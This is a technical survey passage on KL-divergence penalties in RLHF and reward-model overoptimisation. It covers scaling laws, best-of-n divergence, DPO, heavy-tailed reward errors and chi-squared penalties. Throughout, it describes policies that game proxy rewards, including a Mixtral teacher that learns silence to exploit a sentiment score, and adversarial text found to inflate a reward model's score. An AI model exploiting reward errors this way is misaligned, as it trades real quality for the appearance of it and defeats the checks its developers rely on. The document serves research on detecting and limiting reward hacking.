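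On the film-review model, the method estimated the KL divergence at 6.76 ± 0.11 nats, compared with a spread of ± 0.16 for k1. Matching the smaller spread with k1 would take about twice as many samples.

Differentiating the exact next-token divergences gives an incomplete gradient because, as with other token-level losses, it omits the effect of each token on later ones. Amini and colleagues account for this effect by adding a term that raises or lowers the probability of the text so far according to the divergence that follows it.

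They then used this gradient to train GPT-2 to write positive reviews. Over five runs, the rewards and KL divergences varied much less than with the k1 gradient. They also trained 18 models with each method, using values of β from 0.01 to 0.1, and selected the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL divergence. The new method produced 76% of these, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5 nats.

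The extra arithmetic is small compared with the computation needed to run the models. Memory could be a bigger obstacle, since a 1,024-token response involves about 51 million next-token probabilities from each model, while k1 needs only 1,024. Schulman gave simpler storage as one reason to work from single samples. The training results come from one small model and one easy task, so they don't show how much a large policy would gain.

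## Measured quality as the policy moves away from the reference model

A program can track the policy's score and its KL divergence from the reference model during training, but someone has to judge responses from policies at many different distances to measure how quality changes. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. One of the policies moved 250 nats from the supervised model. Human labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, although the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the reward model's predictions were the opposite of the labellers' choices.

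Tracing such a curve precisely takes a great many human judgments, so later studies mostly replace the labellers with a large reward model.

### A gold reward model instead of labellers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that most later work copies. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by PPO with no KL penalty, and scored the responses with the gold model. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

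Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. These curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions, and scores on a single question are more erratic. For example, one question asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 described a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The highest out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

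Coste and colleagues reproduced the same rise and fall with openly available models, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports it with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is a natural measure of distance here. Shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 by an amount s gives a KL divergence of s²/2, so doubling the shift quadruples the divergence but only doubles d. These formulas fitted the gold scores well:

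- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and each proxy. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which is also written β. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means that the proxy's errors cancel them sooner.

The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but by the formula that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at:

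d = exp(α/β − 1)

Its height is βd. The table uses made-up constants to show the two shapes.

| KL divergence, in nats | d | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 0.5, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 0.91 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| 106 | 10.3 | out of reach | 1.55 (peak) |
| 400 | 20 | out of reach | 1.01 |

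By these formulas, best-of-n loses all its gains at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

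Larger proxies had a smaller β, and β changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak score for a given size. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size. However, the position of the peak is very sensitive to β. In the table's example, lowering β from 0.15 to 0.12 would move the peak from 106 nats to 563, so a small error in the fitted β could put the stopping point far from the true peak.

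Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n changes no weights, but choosing among samples still makes some responses more likely than before, so it defines a new policy with its own KL divergence. To calculate it, let u be the fraction of the original model's responses that score below a given response. For an ordinary response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, which gives:

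KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-n sampling with n = 16, the KL divergence from the reference model is ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats. It is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats, and reaching 25 nats would require about 200 billion samples per prompt.

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often and one is better. The best of 16 samples is almost always the better answer, so the KL divergence is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The true value never exceeds ln 2, even though the formula grows without limit as n increases.

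The derivation assumes that the n samples almost never include the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and responses no more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. At n = 60,000, keeping the error similarly small requires responses rarer than one in a trillion. Long answers can easily be that rare, but a two-word answer such as "A sponge" may not be.

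### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

PPO needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak measured quality. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the original policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In PPO, each update starts from the policy produced by the last one, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may come from changes in wording that affect neither the reward model's score nor the measured quality.

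PPO and best-of-n look more alike when their gold scores are plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. PPO at first has a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but it later reaches a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues found something similar with human labellers, who judged summaries from the two methods to be of about the same quality at equal average reward, although the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. The KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

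### Why the gold score falls

Noise in the proxy can explain why the gold score rises less than the proxy score, but not why it later falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with variance 1. On average, half of any advantage in the proxy score is then noise. Responses that score 4 above average on the proxy score 2 above average on the gold model, on average, and those that score 6 above score 3 above. Stronger selection therefore still raises the gold score, at half the rate of the proxy score.

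Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in measured quality mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may have learned to reward length well past the point where it helps. Errors with heavier tails than a normal distribution could also cause a fall, as the next section explains.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation based on unfamiliar text. They trained a language-model head on the proxy's training responses and used it to flag tokens that would not occur at that point in such text. Responses with flagged tokens became more common as training went on. They then paired the policy's responses with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with an 8-billion-parameter gold model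 on 75.9% of pairs without flagged tokens, but on only 58.1% of pairs with them (guessing would give 50%).

Unfamiliar text may not account for the whole drop, because flagged responses were more common late in training, when the policy had learned to exploit the proxy's mistakes. Dai and colleagues also tried KL penalties of several strengths, and the gold reward kept rising only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. They conclude that the region within a given KL divergence poorly matches the region where the proxy is accurate.

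### The KL penalty as early stopping

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of various strengths, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Penalised and unpenalised runs had the same gold score at the same KL divergence, so the penalty did not steer the policy toward text that the proxy scores more accurately. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference model, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run at that distance.

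The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, as expected from the formula for the optimal policy, which has the highest average score possible at its distance from the reference model. But the extra proxy score brought no measurable gain in gold score. A developer comparing runs by proxy score and KL divergence would prefer the penalised ones, even though their responses were no better. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their other experiments.

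On this evidence, the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model but doesn't make the reward more reliable along the way. This limit is still useful because an unpenalised run keeps moving until someone stops it. However, the penalty's weight has to suit the proxy reward, as Coste and colleagues found that too strong a penalty also lowers the gold score achieved.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be "particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the training run's settings. PPO's clipping already slows the policy's movement away from its starting point, and they do not know why this seems to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. Lambert takes the opposite view, that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence but may need more training steps to reach it. Timing may matter too, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates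 Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from lowering the penalty's weight during training than from keeping it fixed. The early-stopping result is a direct measurement, but it comes from one combination of policy, proxy and training settings.

Retraining the reward model could change the curve itself. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the total gold score is:

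k × (d/k) × [α − β ln(d/k)] = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The gain from retraining over k rounds is βd ln k. With the table's constants and d = 10.3, four rounds would add about 2.1 to the peak of 1.55. The researchers did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very short rounds because the formula is wrong close to the reference model.

### The same rise and fall without a reward head

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and its original experiments left open whether it leads to overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied the question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three use the same quantity x, the difference between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses multiplied by the penalty's weight, β.

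| Method | Loss | What happens as x grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −ln σ(x) | the loss keeps falling |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | the loss stays at zero once x reaches 1 |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | the loss rises again once x passes 1 |

The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. GPT-4, rather than a gold model, compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With small values of β, which allow large divergences, the policies usually performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. They had not yet been trained on any comparison twice, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot explain the decline.

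At the same β, IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO and SLiC did, and it was less prone to overoptimisation. IPO's loss pulls x back when it exceeds its target, while SLiC's only stops pushing x higher. Model size mattered more than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from the reference model and began to overoptimise almost immediately, whereas the largest model showed little or no decline in quality under IPO. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a better reward model.

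Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, has the same shape as their best-of-n formula and fitted about as well as the logarithmic formula. The results therefore support using d to measure distance, but they don't show that the logarithmic formula is correct.

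Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that the comparisons leave out. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference model gives equally often. The data contain two comparisons, one preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so it is lowest whenever the two are equal. A policy that gives A and B 50% each reaches that minimum, but so does one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, even though neither comparison includes C. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

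This is hard to predict from ordinary training statistics. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate.

### How much divergence the comparisons can support

More comparisons should keep a reward model reliable farther from the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the average test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. But α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model, and the paper gives no formula for the effect.

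Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Developers have M comparisons and can move the policy at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The expected gain in gold reward is then at most:

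σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, and the smaller bound applies. One bound comes from limiting the policy's KL divergence from the base policy to K nats. Rewards for the base policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Raising their average by Δ requires at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats, which is the divergence produced by shifting the whole distribution by Δ. The gain Δ can therefore be at most σ√(2K).

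The other bound concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at the average. At best, the policy can therefore pick the highest of about 2pM random draws. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, which gives the logarithm in the formula. The extra 1 accounts for the option of choosing a response outside the data.

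For example, with p = 0.001 and M = 300,000, ln(1 + 2pM) is 6.4, so the gain can be at most 3.6 standard deviations. Moving more than 6.4 nats from the reference model cannot raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would increase the useful distance by 2.3 nats, to 8.7, but would raise the limit on the gain by only 17%.

The bound holds for any way of fitting a reward model, even with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues also show that developers can come close to it by comparing every pair within a small set of responses. With 300,000 comparisons, the set would contain 774 responses. For large budgets, the gain from this method is within a factor of √2 of the limit. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow in proportion to ln(pM), which is roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

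The bound levels off but never falls, so it explains why moving further from the reference model stops improving quality, but not why it reduces quality. It also assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the data. A reward head can score new responses because similar texts have similar hidden states, but the theory accounts for this only by allowing the same response to suit several prompts.

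The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with a linear reward head on the last real token. The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model, paired them to make 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy achieved.

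The samples were also reweighted by the exponential of the proxy score, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The table gives the R² of several curves fitted to the peaks, where 1 is a perfect fit. The noisy labels came from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
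| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results rule out gains that grow in proportion to M or √M. √ln M and ln M are much harder to tell apart because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. For the smallest proxy the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies, √ln M fitted significantly better when the labels were exact. The fit is impressive given that the theory assumes normally distributed gold rewards and the actual rewards were not exactly normal. For all four prompts that the researchers examined, the distribution was skewed toward low scores.

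The experiments support the advice about KL budgets only indirectly. The fitted curves describe how high the peak is, while the advice depends on how far from the reference model the peak occurs. The researchers also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the gains may come partly from a wider range of prompts. The formula gives the rate at which the budget should grow but not its size, because no one knows p for a real dataset. If 6 nats works best with 30,000 comparisons, the formula gives about 8.3 nats for 300,000, but the developer has to find the 6 nats by experiment.

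Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues used human judges. Unlike a gold model, which applies one consistent standard, people disagree and can be misled by answers that only look good. Stiennon and colleagues' human judgments confirm that quality rises and then falls, but not the particular formulas. Aouad and colleagues' 2026 study also only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, without training a policy by reinforcement learning. Reweighting 8,192 samples cannot produce a KL divergence above ln 8,192, or 9.0 nats, and PPO can move much further than that. PPO also needs more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL budget measured with best-of-n cannot be applied directly to PPO.

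## Reward errors that a KL penalty does not stop

Because the KL penalty takes no account of quality, a policy can make a very rare bad response much more common at little cost, as long as most of its responses stay the same. Suppose the reference model writes a certain response once in a million attempts. The policy writes it 1% of the time and keeps all other responses in their original proportions. The KL divergence is:

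0.01 × ln (0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln (0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

If the reward model wrongly gives this response a score of 1,000 and everything else a score near 0, increasing the response's probability to 1% raises the average score by 10. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is only 0.008. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the response's probability by e^10,000, so that policy would write almost nothing else.

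### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this example for heavy-tailed rewards. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a given score falls more slowly than any exponential function of that score. If the scores of the reference model's responses have a heavy tail and a finite average, then for any target score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy stays within the limit and has an average score above the target.

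The proof uses a high threshold t and gives responses that score above t a total probability of 10/t, which raises the average score by about 10 or more. The table shows the KL divergence this requires, in nats, for three tail shapes.

| Threshold t | Probability of scoring above t | Power-law tail, 1/t³ | Exponential tail, e^−t | Normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
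| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5 million |

Only the power-law tail is heavy. Its KL divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises, and replacing the 10 with any larger number doesn't change this. If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference model must have about the same true quality as the reference model, so the extra score is all error.

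Best-of-n sampling and other ways of selecting high scores don't avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the selected responses returns to the original average as the threshold rises, because very high scores then come almost entirely from large errors.

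The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, and quality might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. With the divergence fixed, the policy can raise its reward only by using that divergence more efficiently, and they expect it to do so by making rare errors more extreme while lowering ordinary quality. They support this with a simple model but don't prove it.

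### Whether reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, though random tokens are a poor stand-in for a reference model's writing.

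Sampling is a weak test of extreme scores, since 16,000 samples would miss a one-in-a-million response 98% of the time. The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring text with an algorithm designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text. Its log probability under Llama was about −1,340, or roughly −10 per token. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only 0.026 in average score. (The paper's formulas for these two figures have minus signs where they need plus signs.) A better search might find a larger error, but this result is the opposite of the opening example, because the error is small and occurs on text that the reference model would almost never write.

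*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reported a less reassuring result for a different reward model, built on the text-classification network DeBERTa. It exploited the reward model by manipulating tokens, and under a KL penalty the resulting scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. A penalty based on the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios, reduced the tail. But "heavier than normal" is a weaker condition than Kwa and colleagues' definition, and their theorem concerns scores on the reference model's text, before any optimisation.

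Light tails limit the damage from reward errors. The square-root limit on gains given earlier for normally distributed rewards also holds for sub-Gaussian scores, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that no algorithm can exceed this limit. If the error has a standard deviation of σ, the limit allows the average error to rise by 0.4σ at 0.082 nats but 4.5σ at 10 nats, so a policy still has plenty of room to exploit mistakes.

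Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace this upper limit with an exact result for the optimal policy, whose average score rises by β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, these divergences are 0.84 and 0.68 nats, so the average score rises by 1.52. The reverse KL that training programs report therefore doesn't determine how much the score has risen.

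Light tails alone don't guarantee better quality, either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality rises without limit as β approaches zero if quality has no upper bound, quality and error are independent, and both have light tails. The independence assumption is hard to relax. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exactly right except on responses within one standard deviation of average quality, where its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. Almost all of the very highest scores then go to these middling responses when their errors are large, so however strong the selection, average quality ends up no more than one standard deviation above where it began.

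Kwa and colleagues favor this kind of dependence as the explanation for the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If the reward models in those experiments had light tails, like the ones Kwa and colleagues tested, heavy tails cannot be the cause. Training that favors responses with large reward errors may tend to select ones that are bad in themselves, such as very long or repetitive responses.

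### A reference model that only imitates people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to a reference model that imitates people and still do things those people would never do. Developers hope the KL penalty prevents this, since the reference model is usually trained to imitate human writing. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance because it has too little data to rule it out. It is still a good imitator, with a KL divergence from people to imitator of only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite KL divergence from the people, because it takes the action 1% of the time and they never do.

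Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computer program that could have produced the people's behaviour. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight. One such program might be "act like these people until event E, then do whatever earns the most reward". Until E happens, no data can distinguish this program from one that simply acts like the people. If the added instructions took 20 bits, the program would have about a millionth of the other's weight, and a policy could follow it after E with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. Real instructions would be longer and allow a larger divergence, but the total would not grow with how long the policy continues.

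More training data doesn't help much. It makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but new situations keep arising, and some of them are simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe KL limit grows just as slowly.

The researchers looked for a milder version of the problem in Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral served as both the student and the reference model. The reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, but it no longer mattered once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward. A penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They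 instead built a policy whose total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the policy's KL allowance. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the policy moved toward the same behaviour but could not fully establish it. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat policy's 84.7% of the time. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total allowance, so a low KL divergence per token does not show that a policy is safe.

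Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations (the factor that 10 nats represents). They infer that the policy was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The experiment also doesn't test the theory's claim that high-reward strategies are simple because they pursue reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. And the reward was a crude sentiment score that nobody would want maximised, so the result shows how little a KL limit can restrain a policy, but not how often a reward head fitted to human comparisons would favour such behaviour.

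The main reply to both this argument and the heavy-tail theorem is that training is too limited to reach the improbable responses they depend on. A response with a probability of one in a million would appear about twice in Ziegler and colleagues' 2 million episodes, and the sequence found by attacking Starling would never appear. Cohen and colleagues agree that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. But training can reach improbable text gradually, because each update makes the next step more likely, and the Mixtral policy learned to stay silent this way. The reply also becomes less convincing as developers train for longer.

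Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and any finite KL limit rules it out. As long as the set includes the true model, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models.

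### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence makes large increases in a response's probability far more expensive:

D(π, π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) [π(y) / π_ref(y) − 1]²

In the opening example, the policy makes the rare response 10,000 times as probable. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2, so the KL divergence is just 0.082, while the χ² divergence is about 50. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.008 and the χ² penalty is 5.

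*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a statistical reason for using this measure, D. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference text is ε, its average error on the policy's text is at most ε√(1 + 2D). Suppose the reward model's only error is to score 1,000 for a worthless response that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in reference text. Its root-mean-square error on reference text is then 1, which would look harmless in a test. If the policy produces that response 1% of the time, the average error on its text is 10, just under the bound of 10.05.

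A KL divergence can also bound the error, but this requires more information than the χ² bound, which needs only the average squared error. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) uses a standard inequality that requires the average of an exponential of the error on reference text. One huge error on very rare text can dominate that average, and the average is infinite if the error has a heavy tail.

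The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies a response's reference probability by up to exp(R/β), where R is the range of the scores, while under a χ² penalty the factor is at most about 1 + R/β. In the opening example with β = 0.1, the χ² optimum raises the rare response's probability to 1%. This is much better than the almost 100% under a KL penalty, but the policy still gains 10 points of false reward.

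Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference between the KL and χ² penalties with an example that has four answers. The reference model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two risky answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, once in 2,000 attempts. In a version with 1,000 comparisons, neither risky answer appears in the data, and the reward model swaps their values. With β = 0.05, the KL optimum gives the worthless answer 96% of the time, while the χ² optimum gives the safe answer 99.4% of the time and the worthless one 0.6%. Raising β to 0.15 would bring the KL optimum to 94% on the safe answer, so much of the advantage of χ² here is that it tolerates a badly chosen β.

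The training method χPO replaces the log ratio in DPO, which compares the policy's probability to the reference model's, with the ratio plus its logarithm. This amounts to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. χPO keeps the KL term because a χ² penalty alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the formula for recovering the reward from the policy. χPO provably does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the reference model's data covers well, while DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on how well the data covers every policy that training might produce.

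They tested both methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows the percentage of each policy's summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
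| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At its best setting, DPO did about as well as χPO. DPO did much worse than χPO when β was small or training went on too long. At the same β, χPO also stayed much closer to the reference model, so a larger β for DPO might have narrowed the gap.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar recommendation for reinforcement learning. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation c on the reference model's responses. They measure both gains in standard deviations and define χ² without the factor of ½:

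true gain ≥ (1/c) × [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²)]

For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by 2 standard deviations. At a χ² divergence of 9, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations. At a divergence of 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen.

In the language-model experiment, the score from a larger reward model served as the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and a policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. Policies trained with the best KL penalty scored 16.81 ± 0.27, and those trained with the best χ² penalty scored 16.94 ± 0.07. Both penalties prevented the drop in true reward. The χ² runs were more consistent, but the difference in score is small compared with the spread of the KL runs.

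What the penalty compared mattered more in their simulations of long tasks. When a policy controlled insulin doses, small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalties on how often the patient reached each glucose level helped, but penalties on the individual doses did not. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a single chat response, but they may differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

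Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026, and that many other regularisers disappear by the next model in the same line of research.

### Limiting the policy or correcting the reward

Wang and colleagues argue against relying on any such limit, because maximising a wrong reward within a smaller region is still maximising the wrong thing. They call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the harm a bad reward can do without improving the reward. This view fits Gao and colleagues' finding that penalised and unpenalised runs had the same gold score at the same KL divergence.

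Their alternative assumes that the true scores for each prompt differ from the reward model's by at most δ in total. It chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the true scores. Suppose the reward model scores two responses 1 and 0.5. With δ = 0.4, the policy always gives the first. With δ = 1, it gives the second 25% of the time, in case the reward model has scored it too low. In training, the method becomes a bonus added to the reward.

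They trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model and measured quality with a larger one, whose score is called the gold score. Their best version reached a peak gain of 1.43 in gold score, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Optimising the worst-case score instead of the worst-case regret reached only 0.79. None of the methods had an explicit KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that correcting the reward works better than penalising KL. The new method's gold score could also fall once the policy had moved far enough, so a corrected reward still needs some limit on distance or a good time to stop. The method also uses the KL divergence to set δ.

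*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. A policy trained on the ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. A policy trained on the pessimistic reward model resisted reward hacking without any penalty. This is the most direct evidence that the penalty makes up for a fault in the reward model, though it covers only the errors that the fine-tuning was designed to prevent.

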